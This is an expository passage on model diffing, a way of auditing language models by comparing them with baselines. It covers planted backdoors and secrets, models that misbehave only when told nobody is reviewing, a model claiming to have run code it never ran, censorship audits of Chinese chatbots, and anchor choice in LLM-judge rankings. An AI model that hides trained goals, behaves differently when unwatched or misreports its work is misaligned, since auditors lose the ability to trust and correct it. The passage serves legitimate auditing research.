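| Behavior | Target | Original model | Target with safety prompt | Log-ratio, original model | Log-ratio, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes one country | 6% | 0.1% | 2% | +4.09 | +1.10 |
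| Flatters the user | 20% | 5% | 20% | +1.39 | 0.00 |
| Gives risky advice | 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.00 | +2.08 |

Comparison with the original model shows that extra training made the target promote a country and flatter its users. With the safety-prompted baseline, the explanation no longer includes the flattery, because the prompt doesn't discourage it. Risky advice becomes the most prominent behavior, although the extra training didn't change it. The safety-prompted baseline is therefore most useful for finding hidden behavior that the model would suppress if told to be safe. It is less useful for finding what the extra training changed, and it would miss a secret loyalty that the model expresses just as often under either prompt.

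## When the comparison finds side effects instead of the trained goal

Training a model to do one thing usually changes other things too. A comparison with the original model can then reveal real differences that have little to do with the purpose of the training. This happened with a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Two teams compared its replies with those of the original chat model. Both noticed that its replies were shorter and had less formatting, but missed the assumption about gender.

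Both teams worked only from the text that the models produced. This approach requires only chat access to both models, unlike the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining.

### A model that assumes its user is female

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made the model to test ways of extracting knowledge that a model uses but does not reveal. They wrote 500 training examples in which the best answer depends on the user's gender. In one, a user asks how much iron to take, and the reply gives the recommended amount for women. Another 225 examples trained the model to conceal the user's gender, mostly by declining to state it.

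They also added ten times as much unrelated chat from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, so nearly 90% of the training data had nothing to do with gender. Without the added chat, a small, narrow dataset might have left the kind of trace that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes, making the secret too easy to read.

The model learned the assumption well, but its everyday replies barely show it. Cywiński and colleagues told an AI auditor that the secret was the user's gender and asked it to choose between male and female. When the auditor saw only replies to ordinary questions, it was right 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers wrote the start of a confession for the model to complete, the auditor was right 95% of the time. The secret was therefore easy to extract for someone who knew what to ask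 about, but the two later teams' methods did not start with that information.

### Sorting the differences between ordinary replies

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues studied the model in their February 2026 paper, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent the target and the original the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and looked for differences in two ways.

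In one method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists how they differ. The program groups similar observations, and the language model sums up each group in a sentence, such as "gives shorter answers". The other method runs both models' replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder. It picks out features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and a language model describes them in sentences.

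Kempf and colleagues evaluated the resulting hypotheses on five measures:

- *Frequency*: the share of new prompts on which the difference appears at all.
- *Accuracy*: how often, when it appears, it is in the predicted direction.
- *Interestingness*: a rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.
- *Abstraction level*: a similar rating, from single words at the bottom to overall strategy at the top.
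- *Acceptance rate*: the share of hypotheses that a language model confirms on the prompts that produced them.

The two methods did about equally well on the first three. The method that reads the replies directly gave more general descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate.

An earlier measure had merged frequency and accuracy into something close to this:

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

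Kempf and colleagues object that the merged score is 0.1 both for a difference that appears on 10% of prompts with perfect accuracy and for one that appears on every prompt with 55% accuracy. This matters when the trained behavior is rare and a side effect is common. Another of their targets was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on risky financial advice. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, meaning bad behavior on unrelated subjects as well. Both methods found that this copy gave harmful advice, and one hypothesis about the harmful advice had 100% accuracy but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The copy's replies had also shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and the hypothesis about this had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. The merged score would be 0.03 for harmful advice and 0.73 for short replies, so someone who ranked the findings by this score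 would conclude that the model's main goal is brevity.

The methods also worked on two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where nobody had planted a difference to find. Both methods detected the preview version's greater use of tables, which one described as organizing information and the other as using more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. The methods were less accurate here than on the fine-tuned models, probably because the two releases differed less.

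On the gender model, both methods failed. These are some of the differences they reported:

| Reported difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Original explains things in a more structured way | 97.9% | 86.8% |
| Target gives shorter, less detailed replies | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Target repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Target states false or invented details | 72.0% | 26.5% |

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the models' replies contained a gender difference to find. The target did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out such an assumption. They collected 200 replies to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user, and the original model did so slightly more often, though the difference was not significant. A larger test with 513 suitable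 prompts gave the same result.

On these prompts, the log-ratio for the trained behavior was about zero. The language models that judged the replies sometimes counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user and sometimes didn't, so they could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

### An auditor that writes its own prompts

Researchers at Google DeepMind let the auditor choose what to ask. Their *diffing agent* is a language model that sends prompts to two models, labelled only A and B, and looks for systematic differences. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence against this at the 5% significance level. It has ten turns and can request five replies at a time from each model. It then reports either a difference or that it found none. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair, each time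 from a different starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku.

Comparisons between pairs of real models revealed differences that few people would have thought to test for. When refusing to help with weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro didn't. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne.

To check for false alarms, the researchers gave the agent the same model twice. This is a demanding test because an agent that tried ten independent hypotheses at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They report that the false-alarm rate was generally low, and expect it to fall further if a separate agent validates each finding. This test can show that the differences an auditor reports tend to be real, but not that they are the important ones.

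Another test used planted behaviors. The target replied in French, avoided the letter "e" or used British spelling only when the prompt met a condition, such as mentioning an animal. A language model checked each prompt, and the target received the hidden instruction only if the condition held. The agent often worked out part or all of the rule, and was better at identifying the behavior than the condition. For a target that answered in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words, the agent reported that the switch came at about 175 characters.

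In this test, the baseline was the same model without the hidden instruction, so there was little to find besides the instruction's effects. Even so, the agent in one run again missed the intended behavior. The target was supposed to use British spelling when the prompt contained a spelling error, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. The agent instead reported that the target wouldn't confirm that it was Gemini, which was probably a side effect of a further instruction not to reveal the hidden one.

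The researchers also compared the agent with a nearly identical one that could see only the target. They made the planted changes subtler, for example by lengthening replies by about 10% or changing how many spaces indent Python code. The agent with a baseline almost always did better. In one indentation test, it reported that one model used four spaces and the other two, while the agent without a baseline reported that the target named nearly every cat and dog Barnaby. The target may well do this, but the original model presumably did too. An auditor without a baseline model has to rely on its own idea of normal behavior, so it also picks up oddities that the planted change didn't cause.

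The diffing agent failed on the gender model in the same way as Kempf and colleagues' methods. It reported that the target wrote single paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points, gave final answers without showing its work, and was less likely to mention being an AI when safety was at stake. Several of these differences held up when the researchers spot-checked them, but none concerned the user's gender.

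### What the original model adds to the difference

A likely explanation for the diffing agent's failure is that it found another difference first. It was told to stop once it had validated a difference, and if one model writes headings and the other writes a plain paragraph, the agent has a good candidate on its first turn. A fixed set of prompts can't explain the failure, because the agent could have asked what to wear to a wedding. One of its starting prompts was even a request to roast the user's outfit.

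The choice of baseline made this likely, because the original model differs from the target in everything that fine-tuning changed, including the effects of thousands of Alpaca examples. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and plain, which may be why the target's replies became that way too, though neither team tested this.

A *matched control*, a baseline trained in the same way as the target except for the one factor under study, would remove most of these differences. Here it would be another copy of Gemma, trained with the same settings on the same questions and Alpaca data, but with answers suitable for a user of any gender. The effects of the rest of the training would then largely cancel, leaving mainly the effect of the gendered answers.

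The table gives invented rates for questions where the user's gender matters.

| Behavior | Target | Original | Control | Log-ratio, original | Log-ratio, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one short paragraph | 80% | 5% | 80% | +2.77 | 0.00 |
| Doesn't mention being an AI | 50% | 10% | 45% | +1.61 | +0.11 |
| Assumes a female user | 60% | 15% | 15% | +1.39 | +1.39 |

The assumption about gender comes last when the original is the baseline. Averaging over all questions would put it further behind, since gender matters in few of them. With the control as the baseline, the assumption comes first by a wide margin.

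Cywiński and colleagues also trained a male version of the model on the same questions, with answers suited to men, and it could serve as an approximate control. Comparing the two versions should cancel most of the side effects they share, but neither team reports trying it. The comparison would also exaggerate the result, because it would include the effect of training the male version to assume a male user. If the male version assumed a female user in only 1% of replies, the log-ratio in the example would be 4.09 instead of 1.39.

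A control requires at least one more training run, and more if the developer wants to rule out chance differences like those between Gajcin and colleagues' identically trained driving agents. Building one also requires having the training data and knowing what to leave out. That makes controls practical for a developer who suspects a particular dataset, but not for an outside auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. As with any baseline, comparing the target with a control doesn't reveal what the two share, such as a habit of inventing facts that both might have picked up from the Alpaca data.

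### What matched controls have shown

Few studies of model diffing have used matched controls. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a matched control for each of their *backdoored* models, which behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger. One model brings up whales when the prompt contains a code word, and another complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". They trained each control on the same prompts as its backdoored model, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

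The researchers compared each of these models with its original and ranked words by how strongly the difference pointed to them. Words about whales ranked high for the backdoored model but not for its control, so they were specific to the backdoor.

The controls also showed that two apparent successes were false. For one version of the BadMagic model, the best method ranked a refusal word first, which looks like evidence that something switches refusals off. But refusal words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The ranking therefore reflected the refusal training and was not evidence of a backdoor. Another method ranked the trigger itself first or second for several models, but ranked it about as high for their controls. This showed that the models had learned to detect the trigger, but not that it changed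 their behavior.

A control doesn't help if the prompts never bring out the hidden behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five pairs of models from Qwen3 8B. One model in each pair misbehaves when told nobody will review its replies, for instance by not mentioning obvious dangers, while its control behaves well either way. The researchers tried ten kinds of trick prompts on every model and collected 100 replies to each. A language model graded the replies and found the hidden behavior at indistinguishable rates in the models that had it and in the controls.

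Kane and colleagues could tell them apart by briefly training both models on open examples of the suspected behavior, letting only a small share of the parameters change. The model that already had the behavior learned it faster. For most of the five behaviors, the gap was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change, since neither model learned anything with too few and both learned easily with too many.

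They also tried this without a control model, by comparing how readily one model learns different behaviors. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6 35B claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the model's score for faking code runs was 64% of its score with all of them. For the other two behaviors, it was 0%. Another behavior of the same model serves as the baseline, which is much easier to obtain than a second model. The auditor still has to name the behavior to test, so the method is better for checking a suspicion than for finding something unexpected.

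### Is the model organism at fault?

The Google DeepMind researchers attribute their agent's failure on the gender model to the model organism itself. They suspect that many model organisms are slightly "lobotomized", with side effects that are easier to notice than the intended behavior. They suggest that researchers use diffing agents while building model organisms, to find and limit these side effects.

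This defense of the agent is fair, because its task was to find systematic differences and it did. It also fits the results of *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that versions of a quirk were about equally strong, but methods that look inside models still found some versions much more easily than others. A method's success or failure on a single model organism is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works.

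But the defense has limits. The DeepMind researchers tried only one fine-tuned model organism before moving on, so what they say about the rest is a guess. Qwen's replies shrank by more than 80% after it was trained on financial advice, yet Kempf and colleagues still found the harmful advice with their methods. So side effects hide a trained behavior only if the behavior is also rare in the replies the auditor sees, or if the auditor stops looking too soon.

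Ordinary fine-tuning has side effects too, so an auditor of real models can't expect the trained goal to be the only difference. Sheshadri and colleagues did check the AuditBench models for unintended behavior and for loss of ability to follow instructions, which makes their benchmark a fairer test of whether a method can find one particular behavior. But a model organism with no side effects would make the problem look easier than it is. The gender model may be a poor test of whether diffing agents work, but it is a realistic example of what happens when someone compares a model with its original and expects the difference to be its goal. Szablewski and colleagues call the two options *ancestor diffing* and *sibling diffing*, and they too use the ancestor for their main results.

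### Asking a model how it has changed

Side effects are sometimes what a developer wants to know about. A company that trains a chatbot on ordinary customer-service conversations may worry that the training has also made the chatbot more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report such changes themselves in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*.

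They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two chat models, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, that other people had made for all sorts of purposes. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help. The change in each category was:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its original

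They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it. For example, the model might answer that it had become slightly riskier on cyberattacks. Their improved adapter processes the original model's signals separately from the changes made by fine-tuning.

The table averages several accuracy measures over both families of models, with 100 as a perfect score. The *probe* is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

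| New in the test | Always the most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | Improved adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The self-reports contain some information about changes that nobody planted, but they are not yet reliable. On new models and new categories, the improved adapter gave the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56.3% of the time for Qwen, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma, the figures were nearly equal, at 51.9% and 51.0%. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given the probe's results, self-reports have no clear practical advantage in this task. But an adapter can also describe a change in words, and its written reports were much better than those of fine-tuned models without an adapter.

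These self-reports use the original model as the baseline, because every answer the adapter learned from describes a shift away from that model. The answers also cover only harmful requests, so they would not have trained the adapter to mention short replies or assumptions about gender.

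## Rival models as the baseline: company-specific behavior and model rankings

Outsiders can rarely get earlier versions of a commercial chatbot, let alone a matched control, but anyone can query competing chatbots. Each rival differs from the target in many ways, so an auditor compares the target with several and hopes that the rivals' quirks will average out, leaving the behavior specific to the target.

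### Auditing a chatbot against its competitors

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a statistical test for *proprietary alignment*. This is behavior that a provider has shaped to suit its own objectives, such as a chatbot's reluctance to criticize the company that runs it. There is no agreed standard for how a chatbot should answer questions about its owner, so they compare its answers with those of other chatbots instead of with a list of correct answers.

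They have three rules for choosing the baselines:

- They should come from different providers, so that they are unlikely to share the target's policies.
- They should vary in design and training, so that the target doesn't stand out just because the others are all closely related.
- They must answer the same questions as the target, under the same conditions.

The baselines don't have to be unbiased, because they only show how deployed models usually behave.

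The auditor also has to choose a topic. Arbabi and Kerschbaum had GPT-4o write the questions, telling it which model was under audit and asking for questions likely to expose that model. This is a sensible way to check a suspicion, but the results are weak evidence of how the model differs from its rivals in ordinary conversations.

They measure the difference in two ways. One uses an *embedding model*, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two lists is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

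distance(question, model) = average cosine distance from the model's answer to each other model's answer

deviation(model) = average distance over all questions

The other score comes from a judge model, which rates each answer, for example from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (complete censorship or refusal):

deviation(target) = median over questions of [target's rating − median of the baselines' ratings]

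They use medians because the steps on such a scale may not be equal. If the target scores 8 on a question and seven baselines score 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 8, the baselines' median is 2 and the target's deviation is 6. The one baseline that is equally evasive doesn't change the median. If four of the seven baselines scored 8, the deviation would be zero.

To rule out chance, Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare the target's deviation with the baselines' deviation from one another. They test the distances with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between the two averages by the amount that gap would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. They test the ratings with a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random 20,000 times, allowing repeats, and checks how often the gap disappears.

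Both tests treat the questions as a random sample and the baselines as fixed. A tiny p-value therefore means that other similar questions would probably give the same result, but the result could change with a different set of baselines.

### What the audit found

The study used eight models. Two were versions of DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's website and one hosted by Amazon. The others were Meta's chatbot, Llama 4 Maverick (from the open-weight family behind that chatbot), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large and Mistral Large. Of the 250 questions, 100 were on topics sensitive in China, 100 were on topics sensitive in the United States, and 50 were about Meta. The table gives each model's average distance from the other seven, and the gap between its deviation and the baselines' on the 10-point scale, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

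| Topic | Model | Distance from the others | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, own website | 0.056 | +6.0 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.029 | −0.5 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, own website | 0.030 | 0.0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.027 | 0.0 |
| Meta | Meta's chatbot | 0.052 | +2.75 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.030 | 0.0 |

On the Chinese topics, the seven baselines were 0.023 apart on average, and the R1 on DeepSeek's website was more than twice that far from them (p ≈ 10⁻²⁸). On the American topics, it did not deviate significantly. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave similar gaps of 7 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Meta.

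DeepSeek's website also gave unusual answers to questions about censorship by Meta, a topic not directly related to China. Someone who had tested only the Chinese topics might have described DeepSeek's apparent goal too narrowly.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum then repeated the tests with each of the eight models as the target. On the questions about China and Meta, only the model they had suspected deviated significantly. This check is useful, but it could miss a milder case. When any other model is the target, DeepSeek's website becomes one of the baselines. On the Chinese topics, this raises the average distance between baselines from 0.023 to about 0.032, so a target has to be more unusual to be noticed.

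They also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's website and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The larger DeepSeek's share of the mixture, the more the copy deviated. So the scores track known differences in the amount of evasive training data, but they don't show where a real product's deviation comes from.

### The same model on two hosts

The two versions of R1 share a name and presumably most of their training, so comparing them is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing either with Mistral Large. If their weights are identical, the difference on Chinese topics must come from how the two hosts run the model. DeepSeek's website might add hidden instructions or filter the answers, or Amazon's software might change how the model responds. The same applies to Meta's chatbot and Llama 4 Maverick. Neither comparison shows which host's setup causes the difference,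 or which part of that setup.

However, a model can change while keeping its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tested language models for bias over thirteen months, reports that one of them did so during that time.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found censorship in the version of R1 that people can download and run themselves, which means that the weights themselves are censored. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored all 30 answers for 66 of the topics. When censoring, it usually skipped its normal reasoning and gave a stock statement in praise of China. When they made it start by reasoning, it gave full answers to about 98% of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored.

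This might explain why Amazon's version looked normal. A host whose software always makes R1 start by reasoning could remove most of the censorship by accident. Neither team tested this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is part of the model but not permanent, since other groups have removed much of it by altering the weights.

### From unusual to intended

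A chatbot may answer differently from all its competitors because its provider wanted it to, because its training data lacks certain information, or because it is a weaker model. The American questions help rule out a general difference between DeepSeek's website and the other models, but not a gap in what R1 learned about China.

Pan and Xu (2026) tested such explanations more directly in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the five others refused at most 2.8%.

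Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and other models. If censored Chinese-language training data were the main cause of that gap, the language of the question should matter most. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas a gap caused by a lack of resources or different customers should persist on harmless subjects.

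Language had a larger effect in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a test of a Chinese model by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Audits in the two languages could therefore reach different conclusions.

Chinese law gives companies a plausible motive for the refusals. Since August 2023, they have had to uphold "core socialist values" in their AI services, and many have to pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least often of the four Chinese models, although its academic origins might also explain this. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. If regulation did cause them, the companies intended them only as a way to obey the law, and the political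 goal belongs to the government.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum answer this kind of objection by saying that they don't claim to detect intentions. They aim to find "relative deviation" from a set of baselines on a given topic, and they warn that a different set, such as one with more Asian models, could give different results. This is a fair defense of their measurements, but they don't keep to it completely. In the embedding test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviated significantly on the American topics. Their definition counts any systematic deviation as proprietary alignment in the relative sense, yet they call this one a false positive because neither judge found evasion or censorship in the answers. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on the judges' rating scale, which describes what a neutral answer looks like, so the method uses a standard of good behavior as well as a comparison.

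### Traits that all the baselines share

If every company's chatbot flatters its users to the same degree, flattery adds nothing to the target's deviation, even if every company trained for it deliberately. Naseh and colleagues likewise call a refusal *global censorship* if R1 shares it with the reference models and *local censorship* if only R1 makes it. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing dataset on subjects that are sensitive in China, largely because many of the prompts were harmful in themselves. To collect examples of local censorship, they therefore discarded every prompt that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe. This makes sense if the shared refusals are about safety, but the filter would also discard prompts that R1 and a reference model both refused for political reasons.

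The choice of countries matters for the same reason. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. That comparison was not designed to reveal what the American models have in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internals of models from different companies and found features for alignment with the party in two Chinese models and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B.

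There is also no single American or Chinese baseline. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how favorably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The models differed by region, but American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models made for users abroad differed from those made for users at home.

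An outlier can also be the only model that is right. Suppose that any two candid answers are 0.02 apart, as are any two evasive answers, while a candid answer is 0.06 from an evasive one. An evasive target with seven candid baselines deviates by 0.06, compared with 0.02 among the baselines. A candid target with seven evasive baselines gets the same numbers, so the embedding test would flag both targets. The judge's ratings would flag only the evasive target, because their scale defines one end as censorship.

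An auditor can avoid this problem by checking answers against the facts, where there are facts to check. Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, which can be identified as false without comparing it to other models' answers. The rates of completely inaccurate answers overlapped between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek but 8% for BaiChuan, the model that refused most often, and between 6% and 10% for the models from outside China.

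### Rankings with one fixed opponent

Developers also compare rival models to find out which is best. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, called the *anchor*. The benchmark then ranks the models by how often their answers win. These rankings measure judged quality, not goals, but they are still useful evidence about baselines because researchers have changed the anchor many times while keeping everything else the same.

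Ranking models this way assumes that the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that A beats B on 60% of questions, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. Counting the anchor as scoring 50% against itself, the rankings are:

| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
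| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Every model ranks first with one anchor and last with another. No single reward scale can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which preference training also uses, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. A would then score 0.81 higher than C and should beat it 69% of the time, but A beats C only 40% of the time.

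This can happen even if the judge is consistent on every question. Suppose it ranks the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on history and C, A, B on poetry. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A single scale can't fit these results perfectly, though a separate scale for each subject would.

### Letting every model play every other

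In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such inconsistencies in judgments of 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were non-transitive on 4% of questions when the models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved near-ties. Without a separate category for ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rate never exceeded 3%.

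Part of the problem was *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. No three models then formed a cycle in their overall win rates. When the researchers instead used a single verdict with the answers in random order, one trio did, with Qwen1.5 72B beating Yi 34B, Yi beating Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beating Qwen.

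Even without complete cycles, the rankings depended on the anchor. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Counting exact positions is a strict measure, since swapping two nearly equal models changes two positions.

Their remedy is a *round-robin tournament*, in which every model plays every other. They then find the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all the results. With a correction for answer length, the ranking's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.82 to 0.86. For 20 models, this reduces the number of pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking from 17 to 13, out of 190.

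That is a modest gain for running 190 matches instead of 19, so Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament with fewer matches, which pairs each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength. Neither tournament makes non-transitive preferences transitive. In the example with A, B and C, the best-fitting scores are equal, which is fair to all three models but hides that each one reliably beats another.

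### Why average models make better anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, asked which anchor to use when comparing every pair of models is too expensive. They had five judge models compare every pair of answers from 22 models to each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. This let them compare the ranking each model would have produced as the anchor with the ranking from all the pairs.

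The best and worst models were poor anchors, and those in the middle were generally better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-level Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the ranking had 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. It had 21 pairs in the wrong order when the anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, and 20 when the anchor was the weak Llama 4 Maverick. The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did, or more.

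The ranking from all pairs is an imperfect standard, since its correlation with the human ranking was only 0.50. Several single anchors did better, up to 0.58, though some of that may be luck because the highest of 22 results was picked out afterwards. With o3 as the anchor, the correlation was 0.32.

Extreme anchors do badly because most of their matches are one-sided. If two models both lose to the anchor on a question, the result doesn't show which is better. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions contributed almost nothing to the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a question informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of questions were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

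For example, suppose two models have Bradley-Terry scores of 0 and 0.4. Against an anchor with a score of 0.2, they win 45% and 55% of the time, a difference of about 75 wins over 750 questions. Against an anchor with a score of 4, they win 1.8% and 2.7%, a difference of six or seven wins, which could easily be chance.

According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, reliably detecting that one model is better on 55% of informative questions takes 617 such questions. Getting that many requires about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the anchor and about 1,010 with the best anchor, but the benchmark has only 750. They recommend avoiding the strongest and weakest models as anchors, testing an anchor on a small sample first, and reporting how informative it was. Whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the models being ranked, so a good choice for one group may be too weak for the next.

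### From rankings back to goals

The problem with extreme anchors also applies to explanations of goals. A random agent is like an anchor that every competent model beats, so it is a poor baseline for telling two of them apart. Log-ratios are also hard to estimate when the baseline behaves very differently from the models. To find out which of two chatbots is more inclined to flatter, it would be better to compare them with a model that sometimes flatters than with one that almost never does.

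Comparisons between models can be non-transitive when a judge model makes them, but log-ratios for a given reply are always consistent, because log(A/B) + log(B/C) + log(C/A) = 0. If an auditor asks a judge to compare three chatbots in pairs and say which seems more eager to please, the judge could rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. There would then be no overall ranking of eagerness to report.

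The round-robin remedy works less well for identifying goals than for ranking quality. A leaderboard requires one number per model, but averaging over many baselines can hide differences that matter to an auditor. If a chatbot flatters users much more than one competitor does and much less than another does, its average deviation may be close to zero, like the credit for education in Merrick and Taly's income model. Reporting each comparison separately keeps both differences visible.

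When all the comparisons of interest involve one model, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise using that model as the anchor instead of a general-purpose one, and not drawing conclusions about pairs that don't include it. Likewise, a company that wants to know how its new chatbot's goals differ from those of last year's chatbot should compare the two directly, not infer the difference from how each compares with a competitor's.
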